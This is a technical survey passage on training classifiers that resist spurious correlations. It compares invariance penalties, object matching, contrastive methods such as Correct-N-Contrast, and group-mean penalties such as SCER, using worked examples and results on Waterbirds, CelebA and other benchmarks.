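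A model can also overfit the penalty, reaching a low MMD on the training data but not on new data. Makar and colleagues therefore compute the weighted MMD on five parts of the validation data and discard any model whose average differs significantly from zero in a t-test. Of the remaining models, they keep the most accurate. On the correlated bird data, this method worked better than choosing by accuracy alone.

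Passing the test is weak evidence of invariance, because five noisy estimates may not reveal a real difference. The test can also reject good models, since the estimator is never negative and so its average is above zero even when the features are perfectly invariant.

### Continuous attributes and labels

Group weights and separate penalties for each class need variables with only a few discrete values, but an attribute such as age or the angle of a light has too many. Permutation weighting, which *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses to remove shortcuts, extends the weights to this case. It makes a copy of the data with the attribute values shuffled, so that Y and A are independent, and trains a classifier to tell shuffled pairs (Y, A) from real ones. If the two datasets are equally large and the classifier is perfectly calibrated, the odds it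 gives that a pair is shuffled are exactly P(y)P(a)/P(y, a).

A continuous label makes a class-conditional penalty harder to compute, since each value of Y may occur only once. Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, propose a penalty called CIRCE for this case. It rests on an equivalent definition: Φ is independent of A given Y exactly when

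E[ g(Φ) × (h(A, Y) − E[h(A, Y) | Y]) ] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The bracket is the part of h that the label does not explain. Because it does not involve Φ, one can estimate it once, before training the network, by a regression from Y to kernel features of A on held-out data. In each batch, the penalty then measures the covariance between the network's features and these residuals. With suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the exact value of CIRCE is zero only under conditional independence.

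An earlier kernel penalty, HSCIC, also needs regressions that involve Φ, and must repeat them in every batch as the features change. CIRCE avoids this, but its own regression converges slowly. Even under favourable conditions, its error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of held-out examples, so halving the error takes 16 times as many examples.

In 2022, Pogodin and colleagues trained networks to predict a shape's vertical position when its horizontal position was a shortcut, and the camera angle of a face photograph when the direction of the light was a shortcut. Once the correlation was removed, CIRCE had the lowest error on the shape data with a non-linear shortcut. On faces, it was only slightly better than HSCIC.

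A penalty that helps in training may still be a poor test of whether the condition holds. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) reports that CIRCE is generally a much worse test than the older kernel method it builds on. The paper traces false alarms in kernel tests to errors in the regressions. In its extreme example, two quantities both depend on the thirtieth decimal place of a third. They are independent given the third, but they appear dependent because no realistic regression would discover how they depend on it.

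*DISCO* (Kavak, Wolf and Wachinger, 2025) compares these penalties with its own, which measures whether examples with similar labels and similar attributes also get similar predictions. All the penalties act on predictions. The table shows four of the paper's six datasets, with R² (the share of variance explained) for shapes, balanced accuracy for faces and birds, and worst-group accuracy for MNLI sentence pairs.

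| Training | Shapes | Faces | Waterbirds | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.417 | 60.7% | 73.0% | 61.6% |
| Class-conditional MMD | | | 85.3% | 62.7% |
| HSCIC | 0.568 | 70.8% | 85.3% | 71.6% |
| CIRCE | 0.606 | 68.1% | 89.4% | 51.6% |
| DISCO, sampled version | 0.688 | 80.4% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| Group DRO | | | 86.5% | 75.5% |

CIRCE did best on Waterbirds but worse than ordinary training on MNLI. Kavak and colleagues note that it may have led on Waterbirds because they tried 125 combinations of settings for CIRCE and 36 for DISCO. Where the attribute is discrete, group DRO did about as well as DISCO without constraining the distribution of predictions. The case for these penalties is stronger on the shape and face data, where the attributes are continuous and group DRO does not apply. The comparison does not include Makar and colleagues' weighted penalty.

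## Counterexamples: features that meet the condition and still fail

In most of the experiments so far, the test data contained the same subgroups as the training data, in different proportions. Domain generalization, the setting of Li and colleagues, is harder because the model has to work in a domain that is absent from training, such as a new hospital. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) show in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* that features can satisfy class-conditional invariance exactly, classify every training example correctly, and still fail in a new domain.

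### An example with two variables

Each input consists of two numbers:

x₁ = x_c + α and x₂ = α.

In every domain, the label is 1 if the stable feature x_c ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, but the model receives only x₁ and x₂. The offset α is constant within a domain and differs between domains. In the table, every variable is spread evenly over the range shown.

| Domain | α | x_c in class 1 | x_c in class 0 | x₁ in class 1 | x₁ in class 0 |
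|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| New | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains, so Φ = x₁ satisfies class-conditional invariance. A classifier that predicts 1 when x₁ ≥ 1.5 has its threshold in the middle of the gap between the classes and is 100% accurate in both training domains. In the new domain, it correctly classifies all of class 0 but only the quarter of class 1 with x₁ between 1.5 and 2. Its accuracy falls to 25% on class 1 and, if the classes are equally common, to 62.5% overall.

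Moving the threshold does not solve the problem. Any threshold between 1 and 2 separates the training classes, but even the best of these, at 1, misclassifies half of class 1 in the new domain. A threshold of 0 would classify the new domain perfectly but misclassify half of class 0 in training.

The feature x₁ − x₂ equals the stable feature x_c and gives the right label in all three domains, but it violates class-conditional invariance. In class 1 it ranges from 1 to 3 in one training domain and from 0 to 2 in the other, a total variation distance of 0.5. A penalty on such differences would favour x₁, because x_c is lower by 1 in the second domain, α is higher by 1, and the two changes cancel in x₁. Mahajan and colleagues expect such differences in stable features to be common, because handwriting and the bodies in medical images vary between groups of people.

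The example shows that the condition is insufficient, but a good feature can still satisfy it. A feature that records only whether x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 is constant within each class, so it satisfies the condition, and it also predicts the label correctly in the new domain. Mahajan and colleagues state in one of their proofs that no function of x_c meets the condition without additional assumptions, but this is too strong when x_c determines the label.

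Enforcing the condition can also discard useful information. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) gives an example with four domains. One feature equals the label in the first two domains and is pure noise in the other two, where a different feature predicts the label. Requiring invariance across all four domains excludes the first feature as it stands, so the paper requires invariance only among domains that share a predictive feature.

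### Known subgroups and new ones

The guarantee of equal accuracy across subgroups still holds in this example. The classifier has the same accuracy in both training domains and would keep it on any mixture of the two. The guarantee covers known subgroups in new proportions, as in the Waterbirds test set. The domain with α = 0 is not a mixture of the training domains, and invariance between those two does not restrict how Φ behaves in a third.

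Mahajan and colleagues also give a condition under which class-conditional invariance should suffice. If x_c determines the label and has the same distribution within each class in every domain, they conclude that

H(A | x_c) = H(A | Φ, x_c),

where A is the domain. In other words, once x_c is known, the features reveal nothing more about the domain. The proof starts from the fact that neither Φ nor x_c reveals anything about the domain within a class. It then infers that the two together reveal nothing either.

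That inference requires faithfulness, the assumption that effects don't happen to cancel. The earlier feature that was 1 for gulls on water and pelicans on land violates this assumption. It satisfied class-conditional invariance, but it revealed the background once the bird's species was known.

### The slab test

Mahajan and colleagues also trained networks on artificial data with two features. The first, a simple feature, is positive in class 1 and negative in class 0 in clean data. The second, the stable feature, is divided into seven intervals, or slabs, whose labels alternate, so a classifier needs several thresholds to use it. Random label flips limit a classifier that uses only the slab feature to 90% accuracy.

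In the first training domain, the simple feature always separates the classes. In the second, the feature's value is near zero and unrelated to the label for 10% of the examples. In the target domain, this is true of all examples. The table gives target accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| Training | Domains matched overall | Domains matched within each class |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 53.0% | 55.9% |
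| MMD | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| CORAL (matches correlations between features) | 63.1% | 64.7% |

ERM reached 57.6%. Penalizing the distance between the features of random examples of the same class gave 59.5%, and doing so for examples from the same slab gave 77.8%.

The slab feature has the same distribution within each class in both training domains, so the proposition cannot explain the failure of the class-conditional methods. Mahajan and colleagues conjecture instead that the network learns the simple feature first because it is simple, then keeps it because that feature can satisfy the condition.

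The simple feature does not strictly satisfy the condition. Within each class, its distributions in the two training domains have a total variation distance of 0.1, because 10% of the examples in one domain are noisy. A function of this feature alone could remove the difference only by making noisy values look like the clean values of both classes, and then the classes would look alike. But a distance of 0.1 may add little to the training loss. In the target domain, where every value is noisy, the distance from the first training domain is 1.

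The labels for A are therefore too coarse. If they marked the noisy examples instead of the domains, a penalty would act on the full distance between noisy and clean examples. The target domain would then contain a known subgroup in a new proportion.

Mahajan and colleagues also put the penalties at a disadvantage by choosing each one's strength on validation data from the training domains, where the simple feature works well. For all six methods in the table, this selected the weakest penalty they tried, so the test shows that weak penalties fail but doesn't show whether stronger ones would.

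Matching by slab had the advantage of using the stable feature's value, which the other methods did not receive. Even so, its accuracy in the first training domain was 99.9%, which is impossible from the slab feature alone. The network had learned to use the slabs but still relied on the simple feature.

### Invariance for each object

Mahajan and colleagues propose making the features independent of the domain given the object, instead of given the class. An object is a set of inputs with the same stable features, such as photographs of one person from different viewpoints. The training loss is the classification loss plus a penalty on the distance between the features of the same object in different domains.

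The idea resembles the coupled sets of Goel and colleagues, but here some objects may be more common in one domain than in another. A feature can therefore be invariant for each object without being class-conditionally invariant. The feature x₁ − x₂ is an example.

In the two-variable example, inputs from the two training domains with the same x_c differ by 1 in both coordinates. Among linear features, only multiples of x₁ − x₂ stay constant within such pairs. But a neural network could subtract 1 from x₁ when x₂ = 1, subtract 2 when x₂ = 2, and output anything when x₂ = 0, so matching objects does not guarantee success in the new domain either.

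Mahajan and colleagues recognize this risk for rotated digits, where a network could learn to undo each training angle separately and fail at any other angle. Their theorem on object matching avoids the problem by assuming that a domain's effect on an object is partly random, but their own two-variable example does not meet this assumption. They conjecture that limits on model size make such solutions unlikely in practice, especially with many training domains.

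*Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* (2023) proves that this kind of invariance is enough under three conditions. First, the model must have the lowest possible loss on the training distribution. Second, it must make the same prediction for any two inputs with the same stable features. Third, every value of the stable features in the new domain must also occur in training. The two-variable example meets the third condition, since x_c lies between −2 and 2 in the new domain and between −3 and 3 in training. The second condition is the difficult one, because it covers inputs with values of α that the model has never seen.

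### Conditional variance penalties

The idea of an object comes from *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017). They work with a single dataset and no domain labels, but some images share an identifier, for example because they show the same person. For each set of images with the same class and identifier, they compute the variance of the model's outputs, then add the average variance, multiplied by a constant, to the training loss. For a pair of images with outputs f and f′, the variance is (f − f′)²/4.

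The analysis covers logistic regression on inputs in which "style", such as brightness or posture, acts linearly. Without the penalty, a large enough change in style can make the loss arbitrarily large. With an infinitely strong penalty, the worst-case loss approaches the lowest possible value as the data grows, provided there are at least as many grouped examples as dimensions of style.

In one experiment, a model classified people in CelebA photographs as men or women. In training, most of the men wore glasses and most of the women did not. Only 500 of the 16,982 images were grouped by person. The penalty lowered the error rate from 38.5% to 24.1% on a test set with the pattern reversed, but raised it from 2.0% to 5.9% on data like the training set.

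Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also tried penalizing the variance in output among all images of a class. If this variance were zero, every image in the class would get the same output, and predictions would satisfy class-conditional invariance. The penalty did not improve results on the reversed test set, probably because a network that detects glasses already gives similar outputs for most training images of a class.

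The choice of which images to pair matters too. In another experiment, on detecting glasses, the training images with glasses had lower image quality. On test images with the pattern reversed, the error rate was 65% without the penalty, 28% when the penalty compared different photographs of the same person, and 13% when it compared two compressed versions of one photograph. Adding the compressed copies to the training data without the penalty made no noticeable difference, so the gain came from the pairing, not the extra images.

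### MatchDG: guessing which examples belong together

Many datasets do not record which images show the same object, so MatchDG, Mahajan and colleagues' algorithm, estimates the matches in a first phase and uses them in a second.

The algorithm begins by pairing each example with a random example of the same class from another domain. A network then learns features that bring matched examples closer together than examples of different classes. Every few passes through the data, the algorithm replaces each match with the nearest example of the same class from another domain under the current features. Once the matches are final, it trains a classifier with the usual loss plus a penalty on the distance between the features of matched examples.

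The procedure assumes that stable features are more similar within a class than between classes. The two-variable example violates this assumption because values of x_c just above and just below zero are close together but have different labels.

The next table gives accuracy in domains absent from training. For rotated images, the test angles were 0° and 90°. The X-ray task was to detect pneumonia in images from one of three collections after training on the other two. Mahajan and colleagues created a shortcut by shifting all healthy training images downwards.

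| Test | ERM | Random same-class matches | MatchDG | True matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, five training angles | 93.0% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 96.0% |
| Digits, two training angles | 59.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% | 80.4% |
| Clothing, two training angles | 26.1% | 26.9% | 33.0% | 41.8% |
| PACS, average of four styles | 81.7% | 81.9% | 83.2% | |
| X-rays, RSNA | 55.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | |
| X-rays, CheXpert | 60.9% | 55.3% | 59.0% | |
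| X-rays, NIH | 53.4% | 53.1% | 53.2% | |

On the rotated images, accuracy rises with the quality of the matches. With five training angles, about 29% of MatchDG's matches were true for digits and about 18% for clothing. For digits, the accuracy gap between using MatchDG's matches and using true matches grows from 0.9 points with five training angles to 10.7 points with two.

The X-ray results are mixed. Adding pairs made by ordinary image augmentation raised accuracy to 64.3% on RSNA and 57.6% on NIH. On CheXpert, accuracy reached 60.6%, still slightly below ERM. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that variability among the training images is responsible.

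A penalty on pairs does not always improve on adding the augmented images to the training data. *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching* compares the two on five benchmarks, with augmentations designed for each. Adding the images gave an average score of 78.7%. Matching features, as in MatchDG, gave 79.0%, and matching outputs, as Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen do, gave 78.6%.

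The paper's own penalty reached 81.1%. It compares only how much each feature contributes to the score of the correct class. An altered copy may keep the main animal but lose a second one in the background, and a penalty on all features would then train the network to ignore the second animal.

### Learning from a few chosen pairs

Invariance Pair Guidance (Surner et al.) also compares how much features contribute to class scores, but for all classes. It needs only a small set of pairs that differ in the attribute, without domains or subgroup labels.

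Each training step makes two updates. The first reduces the differences within pairs while keeping the classes apart, and the second reduces the classification loss. If the model predicts different classes for the two images in too many pairs, the method shrinks the second update to a fraction of the first.

Surner and colleagues tested the method on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image has the matching background. Each class has only one subgroup, so a class-conditional penalty has nothing to compare. With 124 pairs of the same bird on both backgrounds, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%, versus 37.9% for ERM and 56.7% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Even 40 pairs gave 83.9%. When they applied the losses one after the other without shrinking the classification update, accuracy was 33.1%.

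But the pairs show waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so training now included the missing groups. The earlier methods in the comparison did not have these images, so part of the gain may come simply from training on those groups.

On digits with a misleading colour, the method reached 72.8% accuracy, almost as high as a network that saw no colour (73.1%). But Surner and colleagues tuned its settings on held-out data with the same reversed colours as the test set, and some other settings gave only about 15%.

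The method did less well on CelebA, where an image-editing model produced the pairs by changing the person's apparent sex. Worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, compared with 47.8% for ERM and 88.9% for group DRO. Surner and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the pairs, because the edit often changes the person's hair as well.

*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of images to remove directions from the features of a fixed pretrained network before training a classifier. It subtracts the features of one image in each pair from those of the other and removes the directions in which these differences are largest. In the two-variable example, the only such direction is the one in which x₁ and x₂ increase equally, and removing it leaves x₁ − x₂.

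On Waterbirds, deletion using 240 pairs raised the worst-group accuracy of ERM from 52.7% to 70.1%, while penalizing output differences within the same pairs raised it to 66.8%. Group DRO reached 79.8% without pairs and 81.9% with the deletion. Group labels therefore help more than these pairs when every group occurs in training and is labeled.

Training on pairs also makes a classifier robust only to the changes the pairs contain. In the UrbanCars dataset, both the background and a nearby object are spuriously correlated with the type of car. Using 256 pairs, Bai and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy of 56.7% when the pairs varied only the background, 43.8% when they varied only the object, and 71.9% when half varied the background and half the object, compared with 20.4% for ERM. With pairs that varied only the background, accuracy on images with a misleading object fell from 76.0%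 to 68.4%, so removing one shortcut made the classifier more dependent on the other.

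## Pulling same-class examples together

The pairs in the previous section came from known domains, repeated photographs or image editing. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) choose pairs using a model that has already learned the spurious correlation. They then train a second model to give the two examples in each pair similar features. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead compare the average features of whole groups, which requires subgroup labels.

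### Predictions in place of subgroup labels

Correct-N-Contrast (CNC) begins with ordinary training. If a network cannot memorize the Waterbirds training images, it classifies them largely by background, so a prediction of "waterbird" roughly indicates a water background. Zhang and colleagues prevented memorization with a strong penalty on weights or by stopping after a few epochs. They got better background labels than the network's predictions by grouping its features into as many clusters as there are classes, then assigning each cluster a class so that the assignments matched the true classes as often as possible.

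These pseudo-labels matched the true attribute for 94.7% of images on Waterbirds and 84.0% on CelebA. The Waterbirds accuracy alone doesn't show that the first model adds information beyond the class label, because guessing the background from the bird type would already be right for 95% of training images. On CelebA, guessing sex from hair colour would be right for only 58% of training images, so the first model clearly adds information there.

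Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of pseudo-label errors using digits in five colours, where the colour matched the class in 99.5% of training images. They used the true colours as pseudo-labels and replaced a share of them at random. With 1% replaced, the wrong labels already outnumber the digits whose colour doesn't match their class. CNC's worst-group accuracy fell from 80.6% with no errors to 76.5% at 1% and 53.2% at 25%. The accuracy of JTT, an earlier method that gives extra weight to the examples the first model misclassifies, fell from 78.4% to 70.2% and 43.6% at the same two levels.

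CNC still needs subgroup labels for the validation data. Zhang and colleagues use them to choose the first model by the gap between its average and worst-group accuracy, and to tune the second by its worst-group accuracy. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), which includes CNC as a baseline, lists it as using validation labels.

Later work has looked for better pseudo-labels. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) deliberately biases the first model by removing directions from the image features that a text encoder associates with the class names. *SpurCon* (2026) predicts the attribute with a few-shot method and then trains contrastively.

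### Choosing what to pull and what to push

In the second stage, each step starts from an example called the anchor. Its positives have the same class but a different pseudo-label, and its negatives have a different class but the same pseudo-label. For a waterbird on water, the positives are waterbirds that the first model misclassified as landbirds, mostly because they were on land, and the negatives are landbirds that it misclassified as waterbirds.

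Let z be the anchor's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and let z⁺ and z⁻ be those of the positives and negatives. The contrastive loss for one positive is

−log [ exp(z·z⁺/τ) / (Σ exp(z·z⁺/τ) + Σ exp(z·z⁻/τ)) ],

where the sums run over all positives and all negatives, and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. Suppose there is one of each and τ is 0.1, the value for Waterbirds. If the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the positive and 0.5 to the negative, the loss is 0.02. If the two similarities are swapped, it is 4.02. The full objective gives this loss a weight of 0.75 and the usual classification loss a weight of 0.25.

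With two classes, the sampling also balances the inferred groups in each batch, which makes the results harder to interpret. One of the positives also serves as an anchor, with its own positives and negatives, so a Waterbirds batch of 68 images contains 17 from each of the four inferred groups. The classification loss therefore trains on balanced groups whether or not the contrastive loss contributes anything. On the coloured digits, worst-group accuracy was 0% with ordinary training, 70.4% with a contrastive weight of only 0.2, and 77.4% with the best weight. Zhang and colleagues do not report results for a weight of zero, which would show the effect of the sampling alone.

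### The alignment theorem

Zhang and colleagues define the alignment loss between two subgroups of a class as the average Euclidean distance between their features, over all pairs with one example from each subgroup. Let L_align(y) be the largest such average in class y. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

worst-group loss(y) − average loss(y) ≤ B C₁ L_align(y) + C₂ √(8 log(k/δ)/n).

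B is an upper limit on the norm of the final layer's weight matrix, C₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the layer's output, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. The class has k subgroups, and the smallest has n training examples.

The proof starts from the fact that the difference in average loss between two subgroups equals the average difference in loss over all pairs with one example from each subgroup. Within a pair, the two losses differ by at most B C₁ times the distance between the features. Averaging over pairs gives the first term of the bound, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the second, which accounts for the difference between the training sample and the population. As with accuracy, a bound on the difference between subgroups also bounds the gap between the worst subgroup and the class average.

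For waterbirds, with n = 56, k = 2 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.73 C₂. Even if the features were perfectly aligned, the bound would therefore allow a gap of 73% of the largest possible loss. Hoeffding's inequality also requires the network to be chosen independently of the examples, so the argument works for a trained network only if the examples are held out of training.

The alignment loss does not measure class-conditional invariance. Suppose a single feature follows the same normal distribution, with standard deviation 1, in both subgroups. Invariance holds exactly, but the alignment loss is 1.13, because that is the average distance between two random examples. Suppose instead that the feature is 0 for every waterbird on water and 0.01 for every waterbird on land. The alignment loss is only 0.01, yet the background can be predicted perfectly from the feature.

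If the alignment loss is zero, features are independent of subgroup within each class, but only because all examples of a class map to one point. The proof would also work with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance over all ways of pairing up the two subgroups. It is zero exactly when the two subgroups have the same feature distribution.

### Alignment, information and accuracy

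When Zhang and colleagues strengthened the correlation between digit and colour, models trained the ordinary way had lower worst-group accuracy, higher alignment loss, and features that contained more information about colour. When 99.9% of digits had the expected colour, only CNC's features contained more information about class than about colour.

The next table shows their results on Waterbirds for different choices of pairs. They estimated I(Φ; A), with the classes pooled, by fitting a logistic regression to the test features. The maximum possible value of I(Φ; A) is about 0.69.

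| Positives and negatives | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy | Alignment loss | I(Φ; A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by class only | 62.3% | 96.8% | 0.69 | 0.484 |
| Negatives: other class, any pseudo-label | 82.2% | 95.6% | 0.62 | 0.160 |
| Negatives: same pseudo-label, any class | 86.1% | 93.6% | 0.67 | 0.016 |
| CNC | 88.5% | 90.9% | 0.60 | 0.002 |
| CNC's positives, alignment loss minimized directly | 88.9% | 82.3% | 0.22 | 0.327 |

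Pulling together arbitrary birds of the same class did not improve on ordinary training, which reached 62.6%. Goel and colleagues got a similar result when they required the same prediction for arbitrary birds of one class. Most same-class pairs share a background, so a network can reduce the contrastive loss by recognizing backgrounds.

In the last row, Zhang and colleagues dropped the negatives and minimized the distance to the positives directly. The alignment loss fell by almost two thirds, but the information about the background rose from almost zero to nearly half its maximum. The features were close together but still separable, as in the example with 0 and 0.01. Worst-group accuracy hardly changed, so a model whose features clearly depended on the subgroup did about as well as one whose features seemed not to. Average accuracy changed more, falling by 8.6 points.

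On CelebA, the direct version also lowered the alignment loss, from 0.30 to 0.26, but its worst-group accuracy was 85.9%, compared with 88.8% for CNC.

CNC's value of 0.002 for I(Φ; A) is encouraging but does not establish class-conditional invariance. Bird and background are independent in the test set, so I(Φ; A | Y) is at least as large as I(Φ; A) and could be much larger. Logistic regression also detects only information that a linear classifier can use.

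### How CNC compares with group DRO

The table gives worst-group accuracies from the 2022 experiments. CivilComments is a collection of online comments, with toxicity as the label and mentions of eight demographic identities as the attribute.

| Training | Coloured digits | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 62.6% | 47.7% | 58.6% |
| JTT | 74.5% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
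| CNC | 77.4% | 88.5% | 88.8% | 68.9% |
| CNC with true subgroup labels | 80.6% | 90.1% | 89.2% | |
| Group DRO | 78.5% | 89.9% | 88.9% | 69.8% |

Without subgroup labels for training, CNC came within 1.4 points of group DRO on every dataset. With those labels, it led by 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.3 on CelebA, which is less than the variation between runs. Constraining the features therefore added little to what group DRO achieves by acting on losses. CNC's average accuracy was also lower on CivilComments, at 81.7% compared with 89.0% for group DRO.

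Zhang and colleagues also tried the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues, using the pseudo-labels as domains. This encourages marginal invariance, because the discriminator does not take class into account. Worst-group accuracy was 37.4% on Waterbirds and 28.1% on CelebA, far below the results of ordinary training. Average accuracy was still 87.6% and 94.6%, so it would not have revealed the problem on its own.

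### SCER: comparing group averages

Park and colleagues call their method SCER. Let μ(y, a) be the average feature vector of the group with class y and subgroup a. With two classes and two subgroups, the spurious direction is the difference between subgroups within a class, averaged over classes:

Δ_spur = average over y of [μ(y, 1) − μ(y, 0)].

The core direction is the difference between classes within a subgroup, averaged over subgroups:

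Δ_core = average over a of [μ(1, a) − μ(0, a)].

A linear classifier with weights w gives each example the score w·Φ. Let σ be the standard deviation of this score within a group. The scores of the two subgroups then differ by s = w·Δ_spur/σ, and those of the two classes by c = w·Δ_core/σ, both measured in standard deviations. Park and colleagues prove that

worst-group error = F((|s| − c)/2),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (They write the formula with a plus-or-minus sign in place of the absolute value.)

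The theorem assumes that each group's features are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix. The difference in average features between subgroups must be the same in both classes, and the difference between classes must be the same in both subgroups. The two classes are equally common, as are the two subgroups, but two of the four groups are almost absent from training. The classifier's threshold lies halfway between the averages of the other two groups. Park and colleagues justify the shared covariance with earlier findings that the spread of features within each class becomes more similar across classes as training continues.

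Suppose one feature measures the bird and another measures the background, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 in each. The first feature is 2 higher on average for waterbirds than for landbirds, and the second is 3 higher on average for water than for land. Ordinary training in this setting gives weights proportional to (2, 3). Then σ = √13 = 3.61, c = 4/3.61 = 1.11 and s = 9/3.61 = 2.50. The error is F(0.69), or 76%, for waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, but only 3.6% in the two common groups.

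If the classifier instead has weights (1, 0), then c = 2 and s = 0, and the error is F(−1), or 16%, in every group. This is higher than before for the common groups and much lower for the rare ones.

SCER adds a penalty for s and a reward for c to the group DRO objective. The published training loss differs from the formula because it averages s and c over the weight vectors of all classes. The predictions of a two-class network depend only on the difference between its two weight vectors, so adding the same vector to both can change the penalty without changing any prediction.

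The training loss also takes the absolute value of each coordinate of a mean difference, which can change its direction. For example, (1, −1) becomes (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the original vector. The theorem therefore motivates SCER but does not explain its results.

### Equal means and ignored directions

Under the theorem's assumptions, two subgroups of a class with equal average features also have equal distributions, so Δ_spur = 0 implies class-conditional invariance. Without the assumption of shared covariance, invariance can fail even when Δ_spur = 0. Suppose the average waterbird scores 1 above the threshold on both backgrounds, but the standard deviation is 0.5 on water and 2 on land. The error is then 2.3% on water and 31% on land. A penalty on mean differences would be zero here, whereas an MMD penalty with a Gaussian kernel would be positive because it compares whole distributions.

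The worst-group error given by the formula can also fall when the features don't change. In the bird example, it fell from 76% to 16% because the classifier stopped using the second feature. Within each class, that feature still differs by 3 standard deviations between backgrounds (a total variation distance of 0.87). Retraining only the final classifier can have the same effect, so a gain in worst-group accuracy from SCER is not evidence that the features became invariant.

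Park and colleagues show a two-dimensional projection of the Waterbirds features in which the two backgrounds mix within each class. With group DRO, the backgrounds remain partly separate. A projection from thousands of dimensions to two can hide differences, so it is weaker evidence than an estimate of I(Φ; A | Y).

### How much SCER adds

The table shows worst-group accuracies from Park and colleagues' main comparison. MetaShift contains photographs of cats, mostly indoors, and dogs, mostly outdoors. ColorMNIST has two classes of digits and two colours. The percentage is the strength of the correlation between them in training.

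| Dataset | Group DRO | Best rival | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.6% | 91.0% (retrained classifier) | 91.2% |
| CelebA | 89.0% | 91.4% (ElRep) | 91.4% |
| MetaShift | 85.6% | 85.9% (MMD) | 86.7% |
| ColorMNIST, 80% | 73.1% | 73.4% (reweighting) | 73.6% |
| ColorMNIST, 99% | 38.7% | 47.5% (PDE) | 56.0% |
| CivilComments | 70.6% | 73.7% (LISA) | 74.0% |
| MNLI | 76.0% | 76.0% (group DRO) | 76.8% |

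ElRep penalizes feature norms, PDE starts with balanced data and gradually adds the rest, and LISA mixes pairs of training examples. The MMD method matches features across subgroups regardless of class. It came second on MetaShift but reached only 24.4% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training.

SCER beats group DRO on every dataset, but it leads the best rival by more than 0.8 points only on the harder version of ColorMNIST. The easier version left little room for improvement, because a quarter of its labels are random errors, which no classifier can predict from the digit's shape.

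The 12.6-point lead over group DRO on Waterbirds mostly reflects a weak baseline. Park and colleagues also compared their method with published results for group DRO with early stopping, in the setup of Izmailov and colleagues. There the lead was 1.0 point on Waterbirds (91.7% against 90.7%), 1.3 on CelebA (91.9% against 90.6%) and 4.4 on MNLI (77.9% against 73.5%). However, group DRO had reached 76.0% on MNLI in the main comparison.

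SCER has its clearest advantage when groups are extremely rare or missing. When Park and colleagues removed one of the four groups from ColorMNIST, SCER reached 59.6% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 44.1% for group DRO and 8.3% for PDE. The removal leaves one class with only one colour, but SCER can still learn the effect of colour from the other class if colour shifts the features of both classes in the same way, as the theorem assumes.

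SCER also remained effective when another algorithm inferred the subgroup labels. On a ColorMNIST test with about 70% of those labels correct, its average accuracy was 65.1%, compared with 54.6% for a robust objective without SCER's penalty.

In the ablations, each part of the penalty helped modestly. On ColorMNIST with 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 70.7% with neither part, 71.6% with either one alone and 72.8% with both. Measuring s and c with Euclidean norms instead of the covariance gave 70.0%, slightly worse than using no penalty.

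On CelebA, accuracy rose from 89.0% without the penalty to 91.1% with the spurious part alone, 91.0% with the core part alone, and 91.4% with the best combination. But the 89.0% is identical to the group DRO result that Park and colleagues took from an earlier benchmark, so some of the rise may come from differences in training rather than from the penalty.

### Neutralizing spurious features without subgroup labels

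*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses average features but needs no subgroup labels. Its method, NSF, takes the features of an ordinary trained network and averages them within each class to get the class's centroid. It then assigns examples that lie closer to another class's centroid than to their own to the inferred minority of their class, and the rest to the majority.

NSF then averages the two parts separately and takes the midpoint as the class's neutral mean. Among waterbirds, the 56 on land would count as much as the 1,057 on water, so the background should cancel out of this mean. NSF learns one scaling factor and one offset for each feature coordinate, shared by all classes, to move every example towards the neutral mean of its class. Finally, it trains a new classifier on the transformed features, drawing equally from the inferred majority and minority.

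The theory uses a simple model in which the features are (B·a, y, noise). Here y and a are each 1 or −1, a agrees with y with probability ρ, and B is the strength of the spurious feature. The supplement to *Let Samples Speak* proves that the centroids separate the subgroups perfectly if

(2ρ − 1) B² > 1.

With ρ = 0.95 and B = 2, and ignoring noise, the waterbird centroid is (1.8, 1) and the landbird centroid is (−1.8, −1). A waterbird on land is at (−2, 1). Its squared distance is 14.4 to the waterbird centroid and 4.0 to the landbird centroid, so NSF correctly puts it in the minority. The neutral mean of the waterbirds is (0, 1). The best transformation multiplies the spurious coordinate and the noise by 0 and leaves the other coordinate unchanged.

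In this model, the transformed features are constant within each class, so they satisfy class-conditional invariance exactly. In a real network, one coordinate may respond to both the bird and the background, and scaling that coordinate cannot separate the two.

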